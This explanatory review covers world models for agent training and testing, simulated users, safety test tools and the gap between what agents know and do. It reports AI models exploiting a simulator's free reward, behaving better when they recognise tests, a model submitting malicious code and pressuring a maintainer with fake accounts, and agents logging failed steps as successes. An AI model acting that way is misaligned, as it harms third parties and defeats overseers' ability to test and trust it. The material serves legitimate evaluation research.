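Simia also supports live practice, in which o4-mini plays the software and decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on office tasks that involve one application, then tested it on OfficeBench tasks that involve two or three, using the benchmark's real software:

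| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The team suggests that the simulation gave more helpful error messages. In one case, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini's simulation returned one saying that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. Such messages could plausibly make practice more effective even in an unrealistic environment. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 50 tasks each, so the simulation's lead over the real software may be two or three tasks in each column.

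*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to predict how web pages change, then had an 8-billion-parameter agent practise on the predicted pages. Each imagined sequence starts from a page in a real recording and lasts at most five steps, and half of the training episodes are expert recordings. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, the agent's success rate rose from 15.8% to 31.0%. An agent that learned from logged exploration of real pages reached 26.7%. When the team used the same 120-billion-parameter model without first training it on web pages, the agent reached 20.9%.

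The largest of these projects is *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which the Qwen team released in June 2026. The team trained its world models on more than 10 million real episodes, and the models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. Developers can also specify what to simulate, such as a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, so that an installation fails halfway through and the agent has to deal with it. The team reports that training in simulation produced larger gains than training in real environments alone, and attributes this partly to these deliberately difficult situations, which are rare in real environments.

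### The same model as agent or as environment

A language model that can simulate an environment could also act in it directly. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on a 25-square grid with a reward in one square. When the prompt gave the reward's location, GPT-4 went straight there, so no training was needed. A small reinforcement learning agent trained only in GPT-4's simulation also learned the best route.

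When the reward was hidden at a random location, the best language models found it in 84% to 86% of episodes and often searched the same areas again. A small agent that practised in GPT-4's simulation and then in the real grid learned to search every square, and did so much faster than one that started in the real grid. GPT-4 evidently described the effects of moves well enough to train an agent that searched better than GPT-4 did. Newer models would probably search 25 squares without trouble, so this finding applies mainly to tasks that are still hard for them.

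The study also found that GPT-4 chose the more likely answer too often, a problem that matters more for simulated customers. When told to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, it answered 1 in 86% of cases. When the probability was 0.9, it answered 1 in 97%. If 10% of a shop's customers are angry and the simulation distorts the odds in the same way, only 3% of simulated customers will be angry, and the agent will get too little practice with them.

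### Filling in a state in any order

Most text world models generate text from left to right, so they must generate the prices in an order record before the total. A masked diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can fill in the total first and then prices that add up to it.

Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, trained diffusion and left-to-right language models to simulate environments, using the same 239,403 episodes for both. Three small agents then practised in each kind of model's simulations of three environments that were absent from that data. Agents trained with an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model had higher success rates than those trained with a 27-billion-parameter left-to-right model in all nine pairings of agent and environment, by 5.3 points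 on average.

One likely reason is that the diffusion model's output is more varied. An agent has nothing to learn from a group of attempts at a task if they all earn the same reward, which happened in 47.3% of groups with the left-to-right model and 34.6% with the diffusion model. The diffusion model's output also included things that didn't exist in the environment in fewer turns (3.9% against 8.7%), but the model was worse at copying ID codes and at moving through several pages of results. Filling in blanks in any order may not be the main cause of the diffusion model's advantage, because another diffusion model that could use only the preceding text also predicted states more accurately than the left-to-right model it was built from.

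### How simulations drift

High accuracy on recorded steps doesn't guarantee that whole episodes will be realistic. In Word2World, Li and colleagues let agents act in the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' usual success rate in the real environment. This ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld but 0.67 in WebShop, where the world model had to invent search results.

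For GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, the ratio in WebShop was only 0.16. The world model had learned from GPT-4o's episodes, and a weaker agent gets into situations that GPT-4o avoids. This is a problem for training, because an agent is weakest when it starts to practise, and its behaviour then keeps changing. In SciWorld, using a world model that had learned from four different agents instead raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 with the same number of training episodes.

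Errors are also more likely in longer sequences. In DynaWeb's data, about 36% of actions open a new page, and a judge found 12% of the predictions for those pages completely wrong, which is about 4% of all steps. If the errors are independent, 20% of five-step sequences contain at least one, and 59% of 20-step sequences do. Ding and colleagues found that sequences of four or five steps worked best, since shorter ones didn't give the agent enough practice at completing tasks.

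Masked diffusion reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. The share of state checks passed by Deshpande's diffusion model fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25, while the left-to-right model's share fell from 96.1% to 89.4%.

### How one free reward can capture the policy

Drift would happen even if the agent acted at random. Reinforcement learning adds a worse problem by training the agent to repeat any action that earns a reward, including actions rewarded only because the world model is wrong.

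Suppose a refund agent can follow the procedure, which succeeds 70% of the time, or ask the customer to wait, which succeeds 20% of the time. It can also call the refund tool with an empty order number. The real tool rejects such calls, but the world model wrongly predicts "Refund issued" every time. At first the agent follows the procedure in 69% of episodes, asks the customer to wait in 30% and leaves the number empty in 1%. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each choice by e raised to its average simulated reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%:

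| Round | Follows the procedure | Empty order number | Success in simulation | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 1% | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 91% | 6% | 70% | 64% |
| 10 | 77% | 22% | 77% | 54% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | 96% | 10% |
| 30 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 1% |

Training helps at first, because the agent stops asking customers to wait. Then the agent learns to exploit the free reward, and real success collapses while simulated success keeps rising. A developer who watched only the simulated score would miss the collapse.

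Testing the world model before training the agent might not reveal the fault either, because it affects only 1% of the starting agent's episodes and the world model could look about 99% accurate. Training then makes the failure more common, as with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

### Repairs

One fix is to keep the true state in a database or a program and have the language model simulate only the customer, as τ-bench does. A tool call with an empty order number then returns an error. In Simia's live practice, o4-mini must infer from the transcript what earlier tool calls changed, and it also assigns the reward. Deshpande's method keeps a generated environment but calculates the reward with fixed checks on the state.

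Developers can also supply real observations where the world model is weakest. In Word2World, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when WebShop episodes started with real search results. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues describes a similar method, SPA, which replaces wrongly predicted states with what the real environment returned.

A third repair is to mix in real episodes. If a share q of the refund agent's practice takes place in the real shop, an empty order number earns 1 − q on average. This falls below the procedure's 0.7 once q exceeds 30%, so the agent no longer gains by leaving the number empty. DynaWeb's real episodes come from experts, who would have no reason to try this trick. The agent can't learn from these episodes that the trick fails, but they do pull it towards what experts do. Ding and colleagues found that agents trained only in simulation tended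 to end up worse than agents trained only to imitate. Agents trained with about 40% real episodes did much better, and adding more made little further difference.

Developers can also penalise uncertain predictions. They train several world models on different samples of the records and subtract a penalty where the models disagree:

reward = average prediction − κ × standard deviation

Suppose four of five models predict that the empty order number works. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so with κ = 1 the reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, below 0.7. But if no record contains an empty order number, all five models may make the same wrong guess, and the penalty would be zero.

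Dreamer 4 uses a simpler safeguard, which penalizes the agent for moving away from the policy it learned by copying players. The penalty has a weight of β = 0.3. If we apply the formula that explained the wrong-drawer failures with this weight, the refund agent would leave the order number empty in about 4% of episodes, and its real success rate would be 64%. Stopping training after about three rounds would have the same effect. But the penalty also holds back real improvements that differ a lot from the recordings.

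### When practice has carried over

DreamGym, introduced in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), provides the clearest comparison of simulated practice, real practice and a combination of the two. It is a partial form of joint training. Before each prediction, the world model retrieves similar episodes from a store that grows as the agent practises. The model also generates new tasks from existing ones that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It selects these existing tasks by the variance of their rewards, which is 0.25 if four of eight attempts succeed and zero if all or none do.

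These are the results for an agent with 7 billion parameters:

| Practice | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 80,000 | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Simulated only | 0 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
| Simulated, then real | 5,000 | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

The count of real steps does not include the recordings used to train the world model. The team also tested two other agents and a second training method, for a total of 12 comparisons across WebShop and ALFWorld. Simulated practice alone beat real practice in only two. Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps beat real practice in nine, using a sixteenth as many real steps.

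On WebArena, where real practice is slow and the websites are hard to reset, agents trained only in simulation outperformed those trained on the real websites in all six comparisons. But even the best agent completed only 14.5% of tasks. Generated environments are most useful where real practice is this difficult, although the difficulty also makes real practice easier to outperform.

Training in generated environments has transferred best when the world model had learned from records of the same environment and the agent also got some real experience. Simia is a partial exception because it relied on a strong general model and a few real examples. However, its tests used tasks similar to those examples. Deshpande's agents improved in environments that the world model had not trained on, though the model received descriptions of those environments' tools and rules.

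Skills learned in generated environments also transfer better to similar environments than to different ones. Agents trained in DreamGym's version of WebShop did better on WebArena than agents trained by imitation on WebArena itself, but their performance dropped sharply on ALFWorld's household chores.

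## Whether tests in generated environments can be trusted

The world models that agents practise in can also be used to test them. Testing is especially slow in robotics. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. A world model removes most of that work and can start every policy from exactly the same scene.

A test in a generated environment can be reliable for one question about an agent and unreliable for another. A company with five versions of a refund agent may want to know which is best. Before releasing that version to customers, it also needs to know how often the agent succeeds and whether it would ever do something disastrous, such as wiping the order database, even if only once in 10,000 conversations.

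### How a perfect correlation can hide a large error

Researchers usually compare simulated and real results with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line can have any height and any upward slope. Suppose a world model makes every task easier and adds 20 points to each policy's success rate:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Passes a 75% threshold in simulation | Should pass |
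|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | No | No |
| B | 35% | 55% | No | No |
| C | 50% | 70% | No | No |
| D | 65% | 85% | Yes | No |
| E | 80% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Here r is exactly 1, so a developer who picks the top-scoring policy picks the best one. But policy D passes the threshold even though it fails 35% of real trials. Subtracting 20 points from its score would fix this, but only real trials can show that the error is 20 points, and the error may be different for the next policy.

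A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ a lot, as they do here. Developers often have to choose between two versions of the same policy, which might succeed 62% and 65% of the time. Telling these apart reliably takes about 2,000 trials of each. A world model can easily run that many, but extra trials only reduce the effect of chance. If the world model overestimates one version's success rate by five points more than the other's, it can rank them wrongly however many trials it runs.

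### Ranking robot policies

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a very close match between simulated and real rankings. The team trained a video world model on Droid, the robot-arm recordings that V-JEPA 2 also used, and compared its results with those of RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real arms. Each simulated trial began with the first camera images of a real one. The policy then acted on generated video for 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scored the result from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 trials of eight policies, the correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, about what swapping two neighbours in a list of eight would give. All this took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single high-end GPU.

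As in Dreamer 4, the world model receives no information about the task, which keeps it from biasing the generated trials toward success. The trials also reproduced at least one specific mistake, in which a policy reached for the wrong object, just as it did on the real robot.

The score of 0 to 5 measures progress rather than success. A trial gets a 3 if an object vanishes from the video just as the robot touches it, and a 4 if the video goes wrong later, while the robot is handling the object. This makes the ranking fairer, because a policy isn't marked as a failure when the world model is at fault. But an average score of 3.5 doesn't show how often the robot would complete the task. When Jeon and colleagues used success rates instead, the correlation fell to 0.901. With only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.54 to 0.98.

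The team also edited the starting images to show places where testing a robot is difficult, such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which the team takes as a sign that RoboWorld could vet robots before they work in such places. This is weak evidence, because the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms and no robot was tested in a spacecraft. The result shows that the new scenery barely changed the simulated ranking. The ranking might be quite different in a real spacecraft, where dropped objects float.

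### Why simulated robots succeed too often

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed et al., 2026) tested four types of policy at several stages of training. Each policy started from 20 arrangements of objects per task, both in the real world and in a world model. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation on every task except pushing the block.

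Wang and colleagues tested their world model under favourable conditions. They recorded about 600 episodes of a robot handling the objects for each task, and drew the 20 arrangements from situations the model had trained on. They argue that the bias does little harm when choosing between policies, since a policy that does much better in simulation will probably do much better in reality. That is reasonable for large differences, but it doesn't help when deciding whether a policy meets a required score.

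Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, found the same bias. They trained an existing world model, Ctrl-World, further on its own generated video so that objects would keep their shape for longer. They then used the original and the improved version to test three policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Both versions made the tasks look easier than they were. The improved version correlated slightly better with real results (0.822 against 0.796).

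That difference means very little, because each policy had only 5 real and 11 simulated trials per task. A policy that truly succeeds 60% of the time has a 32% chance of succeeding in two or fewer of five trials. The team reduced this problem somewhat by giving partial credit for steps such as grasping and lifting. But the correlation of 0.822 is based on only nine combinations of task and policy, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.96.

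The largest of these studies points to a reason for the bias. Ma and colleagues collected 324,000 short segments of simulated robot trials, mostly from world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a competition, and chained them into over 10,000 complete episodes. People judged whether each episode ended the same way as the real trial it was meant to reproduce. Rival world models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible but did not show bad actions failing. For example, a gripper that closes slightly to one side of a banana should miss it, but a model that has mostly seen successful grasps may show the gripper lifting the banana anyway.

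Some standard measures of video quality make this problem harder to notice. A measure of how steady the background stays correlated at −0.45 with the human judgements, because a frozen video scores very well even though it does not respond to anything the robot does. A measure of whether objects keep their identity correlated at 0.88, partly because the human scale also gave credit for good video. Models that produced good short clips often did badly over 40 seconds, as errors built up.

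The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates on four tasks, although the team says generated video still shows too few of the failures that depend on contact. The headline improvement of 14.9% is the gain over a general video model in the average of six video measures, one of which is how attractive the picture looks, so it does not measure how accurately GigaWorld-1 predicts success.

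### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, a language model plays only the customer, but it's hard to check how accurately it does so. Li and colleagues point out in their survey of text world models that a text environment rarely has a single right next state. This is especially true when the environment simulates a person. A customer told that a refund will take ten days might accept, complain, ask an unrelated question or leave.

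Most developers prompt an ordinary chat model to play the customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that such models make poor users because they were trained to be good assistants. They tend to state everything they want clearly and at once, and they rarely end a conversation, whereas real users reveal information in pieces, word things badly and give up.

The team instead trained a model called UserLM to predict the human side of real conversations (384,000 of them, by Li and colleagues' count). They then had GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics problems. GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when a prompted chat model played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM did. The problems were the same, so the 17-point drop came entirely from how the simulated user behaved. The 57.4% figure may be too low, though, since a simulated user can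 also be more difficult than a real one.

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people directly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers in τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The agent succeeded less often with simulated customers than with human participants on hard tasks, and more often on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also a poorer match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other participants.

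*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were generally too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed frustration or left things vague. As a result, agents tended to succeed more often with them than with people.

These errors can't be removed by subtracting a fixed number of points, because they vary with the task and the customer. They can even put agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent X succeeds with 90% of calm customers and 40% of frustrated ones, while agent Y succeeds with 85% and 70%:

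| Share of frustrated customers | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the real shop | 75% | 81% |
| 5%, as in the simulation | 88% | 84% |

The company would choose X and lose about six points of real success. Rankings of robot policies have been more reliable, perhaps because tables and mugs, unlike people, don't react to politeness.

### Simulated tools and their consequences

Safety tests need to put an agent in situations where it could do serious damage. Building a realistic mock-up of each situation by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use language models to simulate both the software and the user.

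*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind. The agent called a tool, such as one for bank transfers, and GPT-4 wrote what the tool would have returned. Another version of the emulator set up circumstances in which a careless agent was likely to cause harm. A language model then judged the transcript. The tests covered 36 sets of tools and 144 situations, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of them. Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really have happened.

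In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, and a model called the auditor then simulates the users and tools over many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. Another model scores the transcript for signs of deception and other worrying behaviour. In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 models.

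Petri is good at finding behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but its findings can be hard to interpret. For example, some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing by their employer even when it was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following the pattern of a familiar story rather than weighing the harm. If so, a generated scenario that reads like a story about a corrupt company may bring out behaviour that would be much rarer in an ordinary office.

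Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates many scenarios around one specified behaviour to measure how often it occurs. Because these scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, an agent that leaked a password in 8% of them wouldn't necessarily leak one in 8% of its normal work. Petri 2.0, from January 2026, added a check that makes the auditor's messages more realistic, because models were noticing that they were being tested.

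### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. Both did better when the transcripts showed an agent using tools. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

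A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether awareness of being tested affects how often models secretly break rules or hide information. The models did this less often when the researchers changed their written reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more often when the changes made them less aware. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

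Anthropic reached a similar result in 2025 by a different method. It suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, although the model still behaved well most of the time. So some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them.

When models recognise tests, this can distort comparisons between them as well as the measured rates of misbehaviour. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of risky situations, whether or not it is being tested. Model B misbehaves in 20% of real ones but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Model B will misbehave in only 4% of tests and look safer than A, although it misbehaves twice as often in real situations. Making the tests more realistic helps, but a developer can't easily confirm that a model no longer recognises them, since it can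 do so without mentioning it.

### A test that reached the real world

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reports that no harm resulted.

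The model may have attacked because it thought the project was part of the exercise. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario, and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against that explanation, though the model might not have believed what it was told. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often answered that the attack would be harmful, so a test made up only of questions would have missed the problem.

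Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognizing the test, or both.

The incident is a strong argument for generated environments, because a model tested in one cannot harass a real maintainer. It also shows that these environments have to reproduce the long tasks, websites and accounts involved in the incident, since a simulation without them might have given the model no opportunity to misbehave.

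### Which results to rely on

Generated tests are most useful for ranking. For robots, they can already narrow a long list of policies to a few, if the policies differ substantially and the tasks resemble the world model's training data. Rankings of customer-service agents need more caution, because the result can depend on the simulated customer's temper. Safety rankings need the most caution, because models differ in how well they recognise that they are being tested.

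Generated tests don't yet give reliable success rates on their own. A developer can correct them with real trials, but this only modestly reduces the number of real trials needed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of a very large number of simulated trials. The developer then runs 40 real trials and repeats each one in simulation from the same starting point. The policy succeeds in 34 of these simulated trials and 26 of the real ones, so the corrected estimate is 65%. Even in the best case, where every disagreement is a simulated success that failed in reality, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 15 from the 40 real trials alone. To save many more real trials, the world model has to predict the outcomes of individual trials correctly, and a high correlation between average success rates in simulation and reality doesn't show that it can.

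Generated tests can turn up examples of rare dangerous behaviour, but passing them doesn't show that an agent is safe. If an agent never wipes the database in 3,000 simulated conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that it does so less than once in 1,000 conversations of that kind. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations, which is feasible. But these figures apply only to the simulation. The real software may have a fault that the world model never learned, and the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. None of the four robot studies tested for rare accidents, and Ma and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't fully cover safety-critical uses.

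## Whether agents act on what they represent

Under the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, a capable agent's choices reveal what it has learned about its environment. But an agent may have information that it fails to use. A refund agent might write that an order is too old for a refund and then issue the refund. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, where "knowing" means only that the model states the right answer or encodes it in its features. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that can write a correct program to solve a problem but make mistakes when they carry out the same steps themselves. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

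An agent can act badly because it misreads the situation or because it responds badly to a correct reading, and the two failures need different fixes. To tell them apart, researchers compare the agent's actions with its written reasoning or its internal features.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe tests whether a simple classifier can read a fact from a model's features. Suppose researchers want to know whether a refund agent's features record that its last tool call failed. They run the agent on many transcripts, save the feature vector h from one layer just before the agent chooses its next action, and label each transcript by whether the call worked. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make

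p(worked) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

match the labels as closely as possible. The agent's own weights stay the same. Finally, they test the probe on transcripts that they kept out of its training.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC. Suppose the probe gives three successful calls scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed calls scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with a perfect 1.0 can still lead to bad decisions if its developers choose the wrong threshold.

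A high AUROC shows that a linear probe can read the information from the features, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether the agent uses it, researchers have to change the features and see whether the action changes. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the agent inferred anything. If the transcript contains the words "refund failed", the probe may only have learned to detect those words. A low AUROC is also ambiguous, because the features may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

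### Right calculation, wrong button

The gap can show up without any probe. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a bandit task, in which a player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own average, so the player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score:

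score = average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

A button's bonus is infinite until the player first presses it, and shrinks as the player presses it more often. The team told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them.

The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them (64% according to the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, pressing the best button it had already tried. For example, after trying four of ten buttons, the model might correctly calculate that it should press a new one, then press the best of the four again.

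The gap in this task comes largely from a failure to explore. When made to try every button once at the start, Gemma2 27B did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently choose well among options it had already tried.

The team also used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on reasoning the models had generated themselves. Both models earned more reward after training, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train, and the paper's main text doesn't compare the gap before and after training.

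*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method meant to narrow the gap between what agents know and what they do when answering questions about scientific papers. For example, a small model may correctly conclude that the answer is in another section of the paper but keep repeating the same search. The team trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to draft a plan before acting, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Across two benchmarks, a combined score for accuracy and number of steps improved by an average of 5.5% for the smaller model and 3.2% for the larger one. But an agent can become more efficient for other reasons, so this too is only indirect evidence of a smaller gap.

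### Separating bad inference from bad action

A formula gives the right action in a bandit task, but in most real tasks nobody knows how well an agent could have done with the information it had. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a simulation where they could estimate this. The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including customer demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, switch between normal and stressed states. Each week, the agent reads noisy signs of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port. It then writes down what it thinks is happening and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 per unit, and each sale lost for lack of stock costs $20.

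The reference policy sees exactly the same signs as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, samples about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. A simple rule that ignores the signs and always restocks to a fixed level provides a lower benchmark. The agent's score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

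In one scenario the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26. These were the results over 50 scenarios:

| Model | Stress episodes noticed | Average skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

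The models detected problems about equally often, usually within a week, but differed greatly in how well they responded. Grok and DeepSeek would have done better on average if they had ignored the signs.

The mistakes included ordering both too little and too much. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port but then stopped ordering by sea, because it counted 104 units in transit as available stock although many were stuck behind the congestion. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when it already had 117 in transit and weekly demand was about 20. It was still paying storage costs after the closure ended.

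Some of the shortfall may still come from bad inference. The reference policy has the exact probability that each condition will start or end, while the agent gets only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan also count a problem as noticed if the agent names it, even if the agent misjudges how long it will last. Claude's mistake with the port was partly about when the goods would arrive. The study shows that naming the problem is not enough, but it doesn't cleanly separate inference from action.

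### What models encode about an opponent

Written reasoning may leave out information that a model's features contain. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' written reasoning with their features in three games with hidden information: repeated matrix games, in which two players each choose A or B and a table gives the payoffs; a version of poker with three players and 20 cards; and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

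The team trained probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the features of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B just before each model acted. They also asked the models to state the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five kinds of fact tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the team couldn't train an ordinary linear probe and used a cruder method.

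In the matrix games, they also calculated what each model could have scored by acting on the probe's estimate. Suppose A scores 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B scores 3 and 5. If the probe's estimate is that the opponent plays A 70% of the time, then A averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and B averages 3.6, so a player who trusts the estimate should always choose A.

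Following this rule would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games. Some of these gains are small, because even a model that picks the better action 90% of the time does slightly worse than one that always picks it. But the conclusion held when the team considered only each model's most likely action. Llama 3.1 70B's own play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimates would have closed 96.2% of what remained.

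One cause was a bias toward the letter A. The model often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. The bias toward A remained even when the prompt listed B first.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the action. They shifted the features along the direction the probe had found, to represent an opponent with a different strategy. In matrix games, the models' play moved the expected way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt had a stronger effect on actions but did not consistently improve payoffs. They acknowledge that the probe's direction may be only one part of a richer set of features that the models use to choose actions.

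A model may also act well without the representation a probe is meant to detect. When the models had to infer an opponent's type from payoff tables, the probes did poorly, sometimes barely better than chance. Yet in a version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best action 94% of the time, perhaps by responding directly to the opponent's past moves.

### When the log contradicts the screen

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) examines a more practical conflict between information and action. Some agents leave routine choices, such as whether to stop or continue, to a small decision model that gives each option a probability without writing any text. This is fast and takes little compute. The decision model reads the current screen and the agent's log of its actions, and the log may be wrong. When a 9-billion-parameter language model summarised failed phone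 actions, 39% of its summaries reported success, even though its input showed that the screen had not changed.

In one example, the goal is to turn on a phone's Wi-Fi. The log records a tap on the Wi-Fi switch and a note that the task is complete, but the screen still shows the switch as off. The decision model gives "stop" a probability of 0.65, so the agent declares the task done. A probe trained on other goals and applied to the model's 20th layer gives a probability of 0.00 that the tap worked.

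To measure what drives such decisions, the team changed one part of the input at a time. These are the average effects for decider-4b, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks built from real Android screens:

| Change to the input | Effect on the log-probability of stopping | Probability multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows that the step worked | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| The log records the step | +1.10 | 3.0 |
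| The log also claims success | +0.80 | 2.2 |

The log therefore mattered far more than the screen. Across all 12 combinations of four models and three sets of tasks (the phone tasks, ALFWorld's household chores and the online shop WebShop), some part of the log had a larger average effect than the observation. After a failed step was logged as a success, the models stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. For one larger model, Kev-9B, the phone screen had a slightly larger effect than either part of the log, but the model still stopped wrongly in 65% of such cases.

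The models' features usually contained evidence that the step had failed. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on the phone tasks and 1.00 in the other two domains. The hardest test used only phone cases in which the log recorded success, so the log could not reveal the failures. The probes reached 0.74 to 0.79 there, while the models' own decisions scored 0.51 to 0.61, barely better than guessing.

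### Where the log takes over

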